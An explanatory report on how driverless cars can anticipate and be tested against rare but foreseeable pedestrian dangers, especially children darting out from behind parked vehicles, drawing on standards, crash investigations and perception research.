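# Autonomous vehicles and rare but foreseeable pedestrian scenarios

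## Background: pedestrians, children and the driverless car

In a driverless car, a computer system does all of the driving. Engineers call this system an automated driving system, or ADS. Several companies now run driverless taxis on public streets. These taxis must handle dangers to pedestrians that rarely arise on any given trip but that anyone who knows streets would expect eventually.

Road-safety engineers call it a dart-out when a pedestrian runs into the road from a place where the driver could not see them, or could see them only briefly. Outside a primary school in the morning, for example, a child might get out of a car waiting in line at a stop sign and run between two cars into the path of one coming the other way. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a dart-out in Santa Monica,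 California, in January 2026, in which a driverless car run by the company Waymo struck a nine-year-old.

The example raises three questions: whether anyone could have foreseen it, whether the car could have prepared before the child came into view, and who decides what is good enough. This particular case is easy to foresee, but someone also has to think of all the similar cases before they happen. Preparing is difficult because the car has nothing to detect until the child clears the bumper. Governments have begun to answer the third question. UN News (2026) reports that United Nations rules of June 2026 require an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, but someone must still decide what a competent driver would have done outside the school.

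### How an automated driving system drives

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic design for a driverless car as a chain of steps. The car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software combines the sensor readings with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is. A perception step then detects nearby objects, sorts them into classes such as car or pedestrian, and estimates the position and speed of each. A prediction step forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning step uses those forecasts to choose a safe and reasonably comfortable path and speed, and a control step turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

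In the school example, the sensors detect only the stopped cars while the child is behind the bumper, so perception yields no pedestrian and prediction yields no path. A planner that works only from forecast paths has no basis for slowing down. For the car to slow before the child appears, some part of the chain has to account for a person the sensors have not yet detected. That could be a simple speed rule for passing stopped cars, or an estimate of the chance that somebody will step out.

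Newer "end-to-end" systems blur the steps because developers train the whole chain together, from camera image to steering command, so that every part adjusts to the quality of the final driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that these systems still have a structure, but with coupled parts. The survey judges such a system by whether its structure, training and evaluation together support safe planning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe training in two phases. In the first, the network learns to copy recorded human driving, which works well for everyday traffic but poorly for rare events, because the recordings contain few of them and people react to them inconsistently. In the second, developers reward the network for safer behaviour on difficult cases, some from the fleet and some from simulation.

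Nebot and Berrio Perez see this second phase as the way to achieve driving that is safer than a human's, though they grant that the design of the rewards and the realism of the simulation limit it. These limits matter a good deal for dart-outs, because a simulated child runs out only where, and only as often as, someone has arranged. One large network is also harder to inspect than a system with separate steps. An engineer may have to infer from how the car behaves whether it was allowing for a hidden pedestrian, instead of looking this up in the planner.

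### Levels, operating limits and remote help

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels: none (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5). Up to Level 2, a human remains the driver. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over as long as the system operates within set limits, and at Level 5 there are no such limits.

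ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) limits the term "automated driving system" (ADS) to Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software can perform the entire driving task "on a sustained basis". Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car is therefore not an ADS, since it acts only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. In a car with an ADS, avoiding collisions is part of the driving task the system performs.

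The set limits are called the operational design domain, or ODD, and consist of the roads, times, weather and other conditions in which the developer designed the ADS to drive. One of the standard's examples is a Level 4 feature confined to a mapped-off city centre. The ODD affects what counts as foreseeable. A company that includes school streets on weekday mornings takes responsibility for handling whatever ordinarily happens there at that time. It could instead exclude those streets, either entirely or at certain hours, which is a legitimate way to deal with a danger the system does not yet handle.

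A driverless car usually has no human operator watching it and ready to step in, though people sometimes suppose it does. In remote assistance, a person in an office gives the car information or advice while the ADS goes on driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who do not monitor cars continuously but answer requests from the ADS, which can use or reject their advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The typical one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 to those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds in transit, during which a car at 25 mph travels between 3.4 and 5.6 metres, and the agent also needs time to look and think. Remote assistance is too slow to help with a dart-out, though it may sort out a confusing road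 closure.

It is hard to say how much the industry relies on these agents. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven declined to disclose how often their operators help. Tesla said its operators can also drive the car themselves, at up to 10 mph. Every company assured the office that its ADS would disregard dangerous advice. The senator's staff doubt this, citing a case in which a Waymo car acted on wrong information from an agent.

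### What the car cannot see, and four kinds of event

Occlusion occurs when an object such as a parked car blocks the sensors' view, and it can hide a pedestrian until the car is only metres away. Suppose the car's sensor passes 1.5 metres to the side of a row of parked cars, and a child stands in a gap, half a metre back from the row's outer edge and one metre beyond the corner of the nearer parked car. By similar triangles, that corner hides the child until the sensor is three metres from the corner and four metres from the child, measured along the road. At 25 mph the car covers four metres in a little over a third of a second.

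Roof sensors help detect adults behind parked vehicles, because an adult's head shows above most saloons. They help much less with small children, and hardly at all when the parked vehicle is a van.

With that in mind, it is worth separating four kinds of event, because each calls for something different from the developer.

Every car meets common events daily, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. Developers have plenty of recordings of these events, and a weakness in how a car handles them shows up quickly.

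Rare but foreseeable events happen seldom per mile driven, but a competent person would expect them sooner or later. Examples include a child darting into the road near a school or following a ball into the road. Developers cannot count on ordinary driving to supply enough of these cases, so they have to search for them or create them.

An unforeseeable event is one that no competent person would have listed in advance, for example a hot-air balloon coming down on a crossing. Developers can prepare for such events only by giving the car sound general rules, such as slowing when it cannot classify what is ahead. The label deserves some suspicion, though, because it suits an operator to call a crash unforeseeable.

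Finally, some events are foreseeable but physically unavoidable. If a child steps out five metres ahead of a car moving at 25 mph, the car reaches the child in less than half a second, and no system can stop it in time. At 10 mph, the car takes more than a second to cover the same distance and can stop in time if it brakes promptly and hard. A collision that is unavoidable once the child steps out may therefore have been avoidable if the car had slowed down in the ten seconds before.

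The UN rules deal with nominal, critical and failure situations, which are roughly ordinary driving, imminent danger and equipment faults. *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the work on vehicle rules, uses these three headings. They are a sensible way to organise an assessment, but a dart-out may begin as a nominal situation and turn critical within a second. The headings alone do not determine whether the car should have slowed while things still looked normal.

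### Why a rare event is routine for a fleet

An event described as rare is usually rare for one driver, but a large fleet may encounter it often. Waymo had logged 220.6 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of March 2026, and it put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of 50.7 million miles in one quarter. An event that occurs once in a million miles would have come up about 51 times in that quarter, or roughly four times a week. The mileage covers five metropolitan areas, and Waymo operates in others, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

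In September 2026 Waymo equated its fleet's 270 million miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, or under 900,000 miles per lifetime. An event that a human driver encounters once in a lifetime would have happened to the fleet about 300 times.

The same arithmetic applies to much rarer events. If an event occurs on average once in m miles, independently each time, the chance of at least one in N miles is 1 − e^(−N/m). For an event that occurs once in 50 million miles, the chance is about 64% in a quarter like this one and about 98% in a year at the same pace. These numbers are rough because real events cluster (school drop-offs all happen at the same hour). A car can also meet such an event without a collision, and by Waymo's own comparison, its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have over the same distance. But a developer with a fleet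 this size cannot postpone work on a scenario because it occurs only once in a million miles.

### Why children are different

Children are short, so a parked car that would hide an adult to the chest may hide a child completely, and the child cannot see the approaching car either. *Young drivers' perception of adult and child pedestrians in potential street-crossing situations* (Abele, Haustein and Møller, 2018) reviews earlier work showing that young children are more often victims in crashes involving parked cars than older children and adults are. It also lists crashes with a child in plain view among the most frequent kinds. According to *Demographics, Injury Patterns, Injury Severity and Injury Predictors in Children*, Agran and colleagues studied 345 child pedestrians struck by vehicles in Orange County, California, and found that 53% of the collisions happened midblock and 28% at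 intersections.

Children also start suddenly and change pace. *An Examination of Child Pedestrian Rule Compliance at Crosswalks around Parks*, an observational study in Montreal, found that children walked more steadily when they were physically close to an adult. Children who began the crossing themselves were more likely to vary their speed, perhaps because they were in a hurry to reach the park. In *Roadside experiences of parents of children with developmental coordination disorder*, parents of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder describe them running straight into the road with their eyes on where they want to go. Parents of children with the coordination disorder describe them turning their heads both ways, as taught, without assessing the cars. These are parents' accounts, not measurements, but they are a reason for prediction software not to treat a turned head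 as a sign that a child will wait.

Attention is part of the explanation. A team led by Nilli Lavie asked more than 200 visitors to London's Science Museum to judge which line of a cross was longer, and flashed up a black square on the seventh trial. Adults noticed the square more than 90% of the time, but fewer than 10% of children aged seven to ten noticed it on the moderately difficult version of the task, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Kids and Traffic*. *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations* found that children under 11 looked more at irrelevant things and chose shorter, riskier gaps in traffic. Traffic in that task came from only one direction, so a real two-way street is likely to be harder.

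Even a child who looks properly may misjudge an approaching car. As the car gets closer, its image in the eye grows, which psychologists call looming, and this growth is a main cue that the car is approaching. For a car of width w at distance d and speed v, the image grows at a rate of about w × v / d². A pedestrian has to judge how soon the car will arrive. If it is t seconds away, then d = v × t, and the rate becomes w / (v × t²). If two equally wide cars are both five seconds away, the faster one is farther off and its image grows more slowly, so it looks more like a car standing still.

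Psychologists at the University of London measured how fast a car's image must grow for people to notice. They showed clips of a car five seconds away, each lasting a fifth of a second, to 111 schoolchildren, in age groups from six to eleven, and 27 adults. The viewers said whether the image had grown or stayed the same. In some trials the car appeared slightly to one side, and in some the image also shifted a little, as it would if the viewer's head were moving. The researchers adjusted the rate of growth until they found each person's threshold, then converted it into a vehicle speed.

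When viewers looked straight at a car whose image did not shift, all age groups could detect that it was approaching even at speeds above ordinary urban limits. When the image did shift, adults could detect approaches at up to about 40 mph, and children only up to about 25 mph. When the car was also slightly off to one side, the children's limit fell to around 20 mph, and adults no longer did reliably better than children. Traffic outside the children's schools averaged 34 mph.

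Watching brief clips on a screen is quite different from standing on a pavement. The result helps explain why a child might look and still step out, but it has little bearing on a child who runs out from between cars without seeing the traffic. It also gives a second reason to drive slowly near children, besides the shorter stopping distance, because they are more likely to notice a slower car.

Human drivers do not reliably make up for any of this. Abele and colleagues put 65 men aged 18 to 24 in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian ran towards a ball on the far side of the street and stopped two metres into the road. Fewer drivers slowed for a child than for an adult. The difference was clear when the pedestrian stayed in view, and fell just short of statistical significance when a parked car hid the run. Drivers were also going faster for the child when they were two seconds away, the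 last point at which braking would have been in time. They had noticed the child, since they looked at both kinds of pedestrian equally early and steered farther from the child than from the adult. Young men in a simulator do not represent all drivers, but an ADS that learns by copying people could pick up the same habit, and a safety standard based on what drivers typically do would allow it.

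## Listing the scenarios before they happen

A developer can test a car against a child running out from a queue of cars only after someone has written that scenario down. The work goes roughly in this order. The developer states the ODD, then searches crash and near-miss records for how pedestrians get hurt in the places the ODD covers. Next, the developer does a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the car's own behaviour could cause harm. Engineers then talk to people who know the streets, vary the values in each scenario, and record what they left out and why.

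### What belongs on the list

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics. But a car with no faults may still drive past a school gate at 25 mph because nobody specified a lower speed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers failures of that sort, where the danger comes from an inadequate specification or from a design that performs too poorly. Engineers shorten the title to SOTIF.

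The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. If a car reliably stops for a pedestrian at a crossing, that scenario is known and not hazardous. If it hits a simulated child who runs out from behind a van, the scenario is known and hazardous, and the developer must change the car's behaviour or restrict the ODD. Scenarios nobody has thought of can also be either harmless or hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, gives the standard's goal as making the unknown hazardous group as small as possible. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) adds that the system must stay reasonably available, since a car that avoided hazards by stopping at every parked van would not be useful.

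"Unknown" here means unknown to the developer. A crossing guard may have watched children run out at the same spot for years.

No developer could list everything that might happen on a road, so regulators limit which collisions a system must avoid. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping states that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) point out in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* that developers and authorities may read those words differently.

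ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes a test process in which developers identify reasonably foreseeable risk factors and combine them into critical scenarios. One possible pass criterion is that the car prevents every accident that a model of a competent and careful human driver would prevent. However, the standard covers only limited-access highways. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) works through 24 of its scenarios, in which other vehicles cut in, cut out, approach too fast from behind or drive too slowly ahead. A developer working on school streets can use the same method but has to add pedestrian scenarios.

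Japanese carmakers, whose joint work led to ISO 34502, classify accidents by whether they are foreseeable and whether they are preventable. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver3.0*, published by their association, JAMA, accepts no accidents that are both. If an accident is foreseeable but not preventable, developers must limit the damage. Accidents that are preventable but not foreseeable serve as lessons for later designs, and those that are neither are left to insurance, medical care and the law.

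Whether a dart-out counts as preventable depends on when the scenario begins. JAMA's model of a careful driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. From 25 mph, such a driver needs about 17 metres to stop, even if the brakes reach full force at once. If the scenario begins with a child four metres ahead, the car only has to reduce the impact speed, and the test does not assess whether it could have slowed down on the approach.

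JAMA leaves this earlier phase, which it calls "pre-critical", out of its scope because a car that braked for every potential danger, such as a load that might fall off a lorry, would brake often and put other road users at risk. For this phase, JAMA would instead check that the car obeys traffic rules and keeps its distance. The concern about frequent braking is reasonable on a motorway, but near a school at drop-off, the exclusion removes the only phase in which the car could have prevented the collision. Every scenario in a pedestrian catalogue should therefore begin before the pedestrian is visible.

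De Gelder and Op den Camp propose measuring foreseeability as a rate. The engineer chooses a threshold ε, in events per hour, and estimates E[n], how many times per hour a category of scenario occurs. The foreseeable range of values is the one that satisfies E[n] × (1 − P) = ε, where P is the probability that a scenario in the category falls inside the range. In a test on 63 hours of driving data, the smallest foreseeable gap to a car cutting in was about 3.1 metres with a threshold of one event per ten hours, and 0.9 metres with one per hundred hours. The method requires roughly 1/ε hours of data, so rarer events require more driving.

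A rate is useful because two people can check it, but an average over all driving can hide a danger concentrated in a few hours. Halloween evening is about four of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a danger arises once an hour that evening and never otherwise, a car on the road all year meets it once in 2,190 hours, and a threshold of once in 1,000 hours would exclude it. Engineers should calculate the rate of such events over only the hours and streets where they occur.

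### Streets, hours and records

An ODD such as "residential streets up to 25 mph" is too coarse for listing pedestrian scenarios. It should also specify whether the car drives on unlit streets, on Halloween, and past schools at drop-off and pick-up, because the pedestrians differ in each case.

Crash records show which scenarios to consider first. Abele and colleagues cite US statistics in which 72% of pedestrian deaths happened away from intersections. They built their simulator scenario around street crossing because it is the most common situation in Danish crashes involving child pedestrians.

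Crash records rarely contain the values a test needs, such as the gap between parked cars or the moment a child came into view. They also leave out near misses, which can be found in other sources, such as the fleet's own logs of hard braking and complaints to the city. Engineers can also create new scenarios by recombining existing data. De Gelder and Op den Camp describe work on data from Waymo's cars that combined a set of core scenarios with features of people or places that might affect the system's performance. The resulting scenarios were reasonable to foresee, even though the cars may never have recorded them.

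### A hazard analysis of the occluded pedestrian

A hazard analysis starts from what the car might do, rather than from records of what has happened to people. UNICARagil was a German research project in which institutes from eight universities set out to build four driverless cars for city traffic. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a quick form of hazard analysis on one of the project's scenarios, "Occluded Pedestrian".

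The first step is to describe what the car should do. The car is driving in the centre of its lane on a two-lane street when a pedestrian comes out of a hidden place into the neighbouring lane and heads for the centre line. The car slows down because the pedestrian's next move is uncertain. When the pedestrian stops at the centre line, the car moves as far away as its lane allows and passes at low speed.

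The engineers then list the ways the car could depart from this description. It might fail to slow down, fail to move over, accelerate, brake sharply without cause, or steer the wrong way. Experts judge who would get hurt in each case. They find that the car could hit the pedestrian if it keeps its speed, accelerates, or turns towards the pedestrian. Sharp braking, or steering into something at the roadside, could injure the passengers.

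The method saves a lot of work. An earlier analysis, for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios from 37 malfunctions and 108 scenes. Automatic filtering left 750 for people to assess. Many of the original scenarios repeated one another, because different malfunctions, such as a bad lane detection, a planning error and a false steering signal, can all make the car drift into oncoming traffic. Graubohm and colleagues found that six kinds of wrong movement covered all 37 malfunctions.

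A method that looks for departures from the desired behaviour cannot find a mistake in the desired behaviour itself. The description in "Occluded Pedestrian" has the car slow after the pedestrian comes into view. A car that passes the hiding place at full speed while nobody is visible fits that description, so the analysis finds no hazard. For dart-outs, an engineer should add a lower speed before the hiding place to the description and repeat the analysis.

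People who know the street can help correct the description. Concrete questions work best, such as where parents stop when the car park is full, which gate the youngest children use, and what changes when it rains. A crossing guard may know where children run to meet a parent on the far side. The police may remember complaints that never became crash reports. Asking takes little effort, and the developer may learn of a scenario before a car encounters it.

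### Turning "child runs out" into a catalogue

"Child runs out" is too vague to test. For their simulator, Abele and colleagues had to fix details such as the speed limit (50 km/h) and how far away the car was when the pedestrian started running (50 metres). A catalogue turns each such detail into a list of settings:

| Value | Settings | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2, 5, 8, 11 years | Height decides which objects hide the child |
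| Running speed | 1, 2, 3, 4 metres per second | A faster child is in view for less time |
| Gap | Child 1, 2 or 3 metres beyond the corner of the hiding object | A wider gap opens the view earlier |
| Hiding object | Saloon, van, hedge, queue of waiting cars | A roof sensor may see over a saloon but not over a van |
| Time of day | Drop-off, pick-up, dusk, after dark | Light and the number of children change |
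| Cue | None, school sign, crossing guard, ball, opening car door | A cue gives the car a reason to slow early |
| Next movement | Keeps running, stops after two metres, turns back, falls | The car may have planned for only one of these |

These settings make 15,360 combinations, before the engineer varies the car's speed or the weather. Some are impossible, such as a two-year-old running at four metres per second. The running speeds are round numbers for illustration, and a developer should replace them with measurements of real children. The standard IEEE 2846 deals with what a car may assume about pedestrians' speed.

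The settings make a large difference to how long the child is in view. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 mph, with its near side half a metre from the parked cars and a sensor on its front bumper 1.5 metres out from them. The child runs straight out and reaches the car's path just as the bumper arrives. If the child's speed is c, the car's speed is v and the child is D metres beyond the corner of the parked car, then by similar triangles the time in view, t, satisfies c·v·t² − (v/2 + D·c)·t − D = 0. The results are:

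| Child's speed | In view, 1-metre gap | In view, 3-metre gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 0.71 s | 1.03 s |
| 2 metres per second | 0.44 s | 0.71 s |
| 4 metres per second | 0.29 s | 0.52 s |

A child who walks out slowly through a wide gap is in view more than three times as long as one who sprints through a narrow gap. A developer who tests only one typical case could easily miss the cases where the car has almost no time to react.

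Some situations change so many settings at once that they need their own entries. On Halloween, many children are out after dark on streets with no school, crossing back and forth between houses. Masks narrow their view, and costumes may hide the body shapes that perception software has learned to recognise. Because the date is known in advance, developers can plan lower speeds for that evening or keep the cars off residential streets.

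An ice-cream van both attracts children and hides them. Children run across the road to reach it and come out from behind it, looking at the van or their ice cream rather than at traffic. The van also moves from street to street, so the car cannot rely on a stored map to locate it. A stopped school bus hides children too, and special traffic laws apply around it.

In late August 2026, a two-year-old fell on a crossing in San Francisco as a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the father rushed between the car and his daughter with her stroller, and that the car stopped about 13 feet away. He believes he narrowly saved her. Waymo maintains that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped. Whichever account is right, the catalogue should include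 this scenario, because a child who seems about to clear the road may suddenly fall and be lying in it. Nobody was hurt, so a search of injury records would miss the incident, although reports reached Waymo, the police and the city's 311 line.

Adults can also be low in the road. Someone may crouch to reach a ball under a parked car, or lie where they collapsed or where another vehicle threw them. A person on the ground is only a few tens of centimetres high and does not move like someone walking, so software may classify them as a bag or debris. Useful variables are posture, clothing, lighting, and whether part of the body is under a vehicle. A car that stops for every doubtful object will sometimes stop for rubbish, but this is acceptable on a city street, where it can stop gently from a low speed.

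### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to supervise. According to the NTSB's report, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. The car did not slow down in response to her.

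The system classified the pedestrian at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her past positions, which it needed to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB as finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the full report, however, the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

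The braking rules made this worse. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision by then, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The same delay would have been disastrous if a pedestrian had darted into the road, since a car at 25 mph travels 11 metres in one second.

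The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. In its summary of the investigation, it also named Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. A draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), defines an insufficient specification as one, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition arises. Uber's specification was insufficient in this sense, and the triggering condition was a person crossing where the road had no crosswalk.

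It was easy to foresee that people would cross there, even though ten years of crash records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. An engineer who walked the test route would have had good reason to write down "adult crosses between junctions at night", and perhaps to add "pushing a bicycle", the detail that may have made the classification unstable.

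### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports the main technical finding of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. The car had tracked the woman and the other vehicle accurately, but then classified its own collision with her as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, but in this case it should have made an emergency stop.

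Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes the sequence of events. The woman fell out of the lidar's view, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The car then drove towards the kerb with her underneath. It had also failed to register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a camera on the left side throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked her.

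Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision. That may be fair, but what followed was much easier to foresee, because after any collision with a pedestrian, the person may be under the car. Scenario lists tend to end at the impact, before this danger begins. If engineers had added a scenario in which the car has just stopped after hitting someone, a UNICARagil-style analysis would have covered it in one line, with "improper acceleration" as the departure from desired behaviour and a dragged pedestrian as the result. The desired behaviour would be to stay still until someone has looked underneath.

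California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's statement, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company then cut its workforce by 24%, according to Koopman (2024), a safety analysis based on the two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

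### Leaving things out, and estimating what is missing

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) says developers can either classify the whole space of scenarios or give reasons for leaving some out. A usable record of an exclusion names the scenario, the reason, the person who decided, and the change that would reopen the question. An entry might read "Trick-or-treaters on unlit streets: excluded because the service stops at dusk on 31 October; reopen if the hours change," followed by the name of the person who decided. After the Tempe crash, developers should not exclude a scenario solely because the pedestrian would be breaking the law or solely because the records contain no such crash.

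Sceptics object that no list will ever be complete. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the problem as a heavy tail, in which a large share of the danger comes from a great many kinds of event, each very rare. Finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well. JAMA makes the related point that test mileage cannot rule out hazards that did not arise during the test.

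Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed. In Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. Suppose a fleet has logged 200,000 encounters with pedestrians near schools, and 40 kinds of encounter occurred only once. Then about one encounter in 5,000 will be of a kind not in the fleet's log, or about two a day at 10,000 encounters a day. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to kinds of event that a machine-learning system has encountered too few times to handle reliably.

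A second approach calculates how much data is needed to reveal a missing category. If a category makes up a fraction p of encounters, a developer needs about 3/p encounters for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. For a category that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, that means about 300,000 encounters. Meeting all of 100 such categories with the same confidence takes about 760,000. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) use simulation to estimate the data needed when categories differ in frequency. They add one imaginary category to the known ones and calculate how many recorded scenarios it would take to see them all.

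These methods bound the gap, but less tightly than a safety argument needs. Their result depends on how finely events are divided into kinds. Roßberg and colleagues found that finer categories require more data, so a developer can make a list look complete sooner by using coarse ones. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reported 100% coverage under certain conditions, with more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, but left the completeness of the data to future work. Both studies used recordings of highway traffic, which is far more uniform than traffic on a street outside a school.

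The estimates also assume that future streets will resemble those in the sample, which fails when a service moves to a new city. They count events without weighing harm, even though the rarest kind of event may be fatal. They also depend on someone noticing that an event is new. The Cruise software classified a woman under the car as a side impact, so a count based on its labels would have treated the event as a familiar one. ISO 21448 suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk, and it also covers monitoring cars after release, when many of the missing scenarios will turn up.

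JAMA replies instead that although traffic can produce endless situations, the physical principles behind sensing, movement and braking are few, so a list built on those principles can cover all the root causes. This works better for dart-outs than it may seem, because the braking required is the same whether a child is chasing a ball or an ice-cream van. A developer can cover both by assuming that a body of a certain size may come out of any hidden area at up to a certain speed. The child's reasons for running out still matter for deciding when to expect it, because a car that made this assumption everywhere would have to crawl past every parked car.

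## Anticipating pedestrians from contextual cues

Unless a driverless car can predict where a child is more likely to appear, it has to crawl past every parked vehicle. The usual example of a cue is a ball rolling onto the road. The blog post *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem* quotes a 2012 remark that a human who saw this might expect a child to follow, whereas "artificial intelligence cannot yet provide that level of inferential thinking". The post argues that the remark is out of date, and that anticipating the child is easier than programming what the car does next.

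The post is right that responding to a ball is hard, since many balls have no child following them. But a ball is an unusually obvious cue, and the evidence on subtler cues is much less encouraging.

### Four kinds of cue

It helps to sort cues by where the information comes from, because the car needs different software for each kind.

Some cues are places and times, such as a school, a playground or the drop-off hour, and the car can have this information before the trip begins. Other cues are objects, such as a ball, an opening car door or a line of double-parked cars, which the sensors have to detect during the trip. People can also be cues. If several children are walking along the pavement, there may be another behind a nearby van, and a bystander crouching beside a car may have seen something underneath it. For these cues, the software has to interpret what people are doing as well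 as detect them.

Finally, some cues are explicit instructions, such as a crossing guard's raised stop sign or a police officer's hand signals. A car should need little inference to obey them, but Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses that were signalling traffic to stop.

Several cues were present before the Santa Monica crash. NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The document places the crash within two blocks of an elementary school during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is asking whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given its surroundings, and expects to examine how the system is meant to behave in school zones and neighbouring areas. The neighbouring areas matter because a child may get out of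 a car around the corner, where a map label for only the street outside the school gate would not apply.

### How human drivers use cues

People who see a ball can infer that a child may follow, but they do not reliably act on it. Abele and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced drivers detected hazards sooner than novices. In their own simulator study, however, a pedestrian ran towards a ball, and drivers were going faster at the last point where they could brake effectively when a parked car hid the pedestrian than when the pedestrian stayed in view. The drivers had enough information to expect someone to come out from behind the car, and they did steer a little farther away.

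Abele and colleagues suggest that some drivers avoid slowing for a child because the child might take it as an invitation to cross. They also cite research in which drivers passing children underestimated their own speed. In their comparison of children with adults, the simulated children wore bright clothes and the adults wore grey, so drivers may have responded to the clothing. The comparison of hidden and visible runners used the same figures for both, so it does not have this problem.

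Since recordings of human driving are a poor teacher here too, someone has to design the use of cues and test it separately.

### Maps and timetables

In the simplest method, which uses no machine learning, the car's map stores the positions of schools, playgrounds and crossings, and the software compares the date and time with the school's timetable. The software then outputs a label, such as "school street, drop-off", which the planner can use to lower the speed.

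Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes maps as another input alongside the sensors, a sort of memory that is especially helpful in poor visibility. A map can also provide pedestrian cues before the car reaches the street, when nothing relevant is in view.

Timetables and maps can be wrong. A school may close early for a teachers' meeting, or a nursery may open in a building that the map still labels as an office. Engineers can reduce the first problem by getting calendars from the schools and treating the hours around the official times as busy too. The car needs its sensors to detect anything that moves, such as an ice-cream van.

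### Are children harder to detect?

A car can use other children as a cue only if it detects them. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) tested the 24 best methods from a standard benchmark and found that every one missed children more often than adults.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight deep-learning detectors on street images from four datasets. Two people labelled 20,115 pedestrians as adults or children. The study used only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall in the image and had little or nothing in front of them, so they were fairly easy to detect. A pedestrian counted as missed unless the detector drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was more than half the area the two boxes covered together.

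| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster RCNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% |

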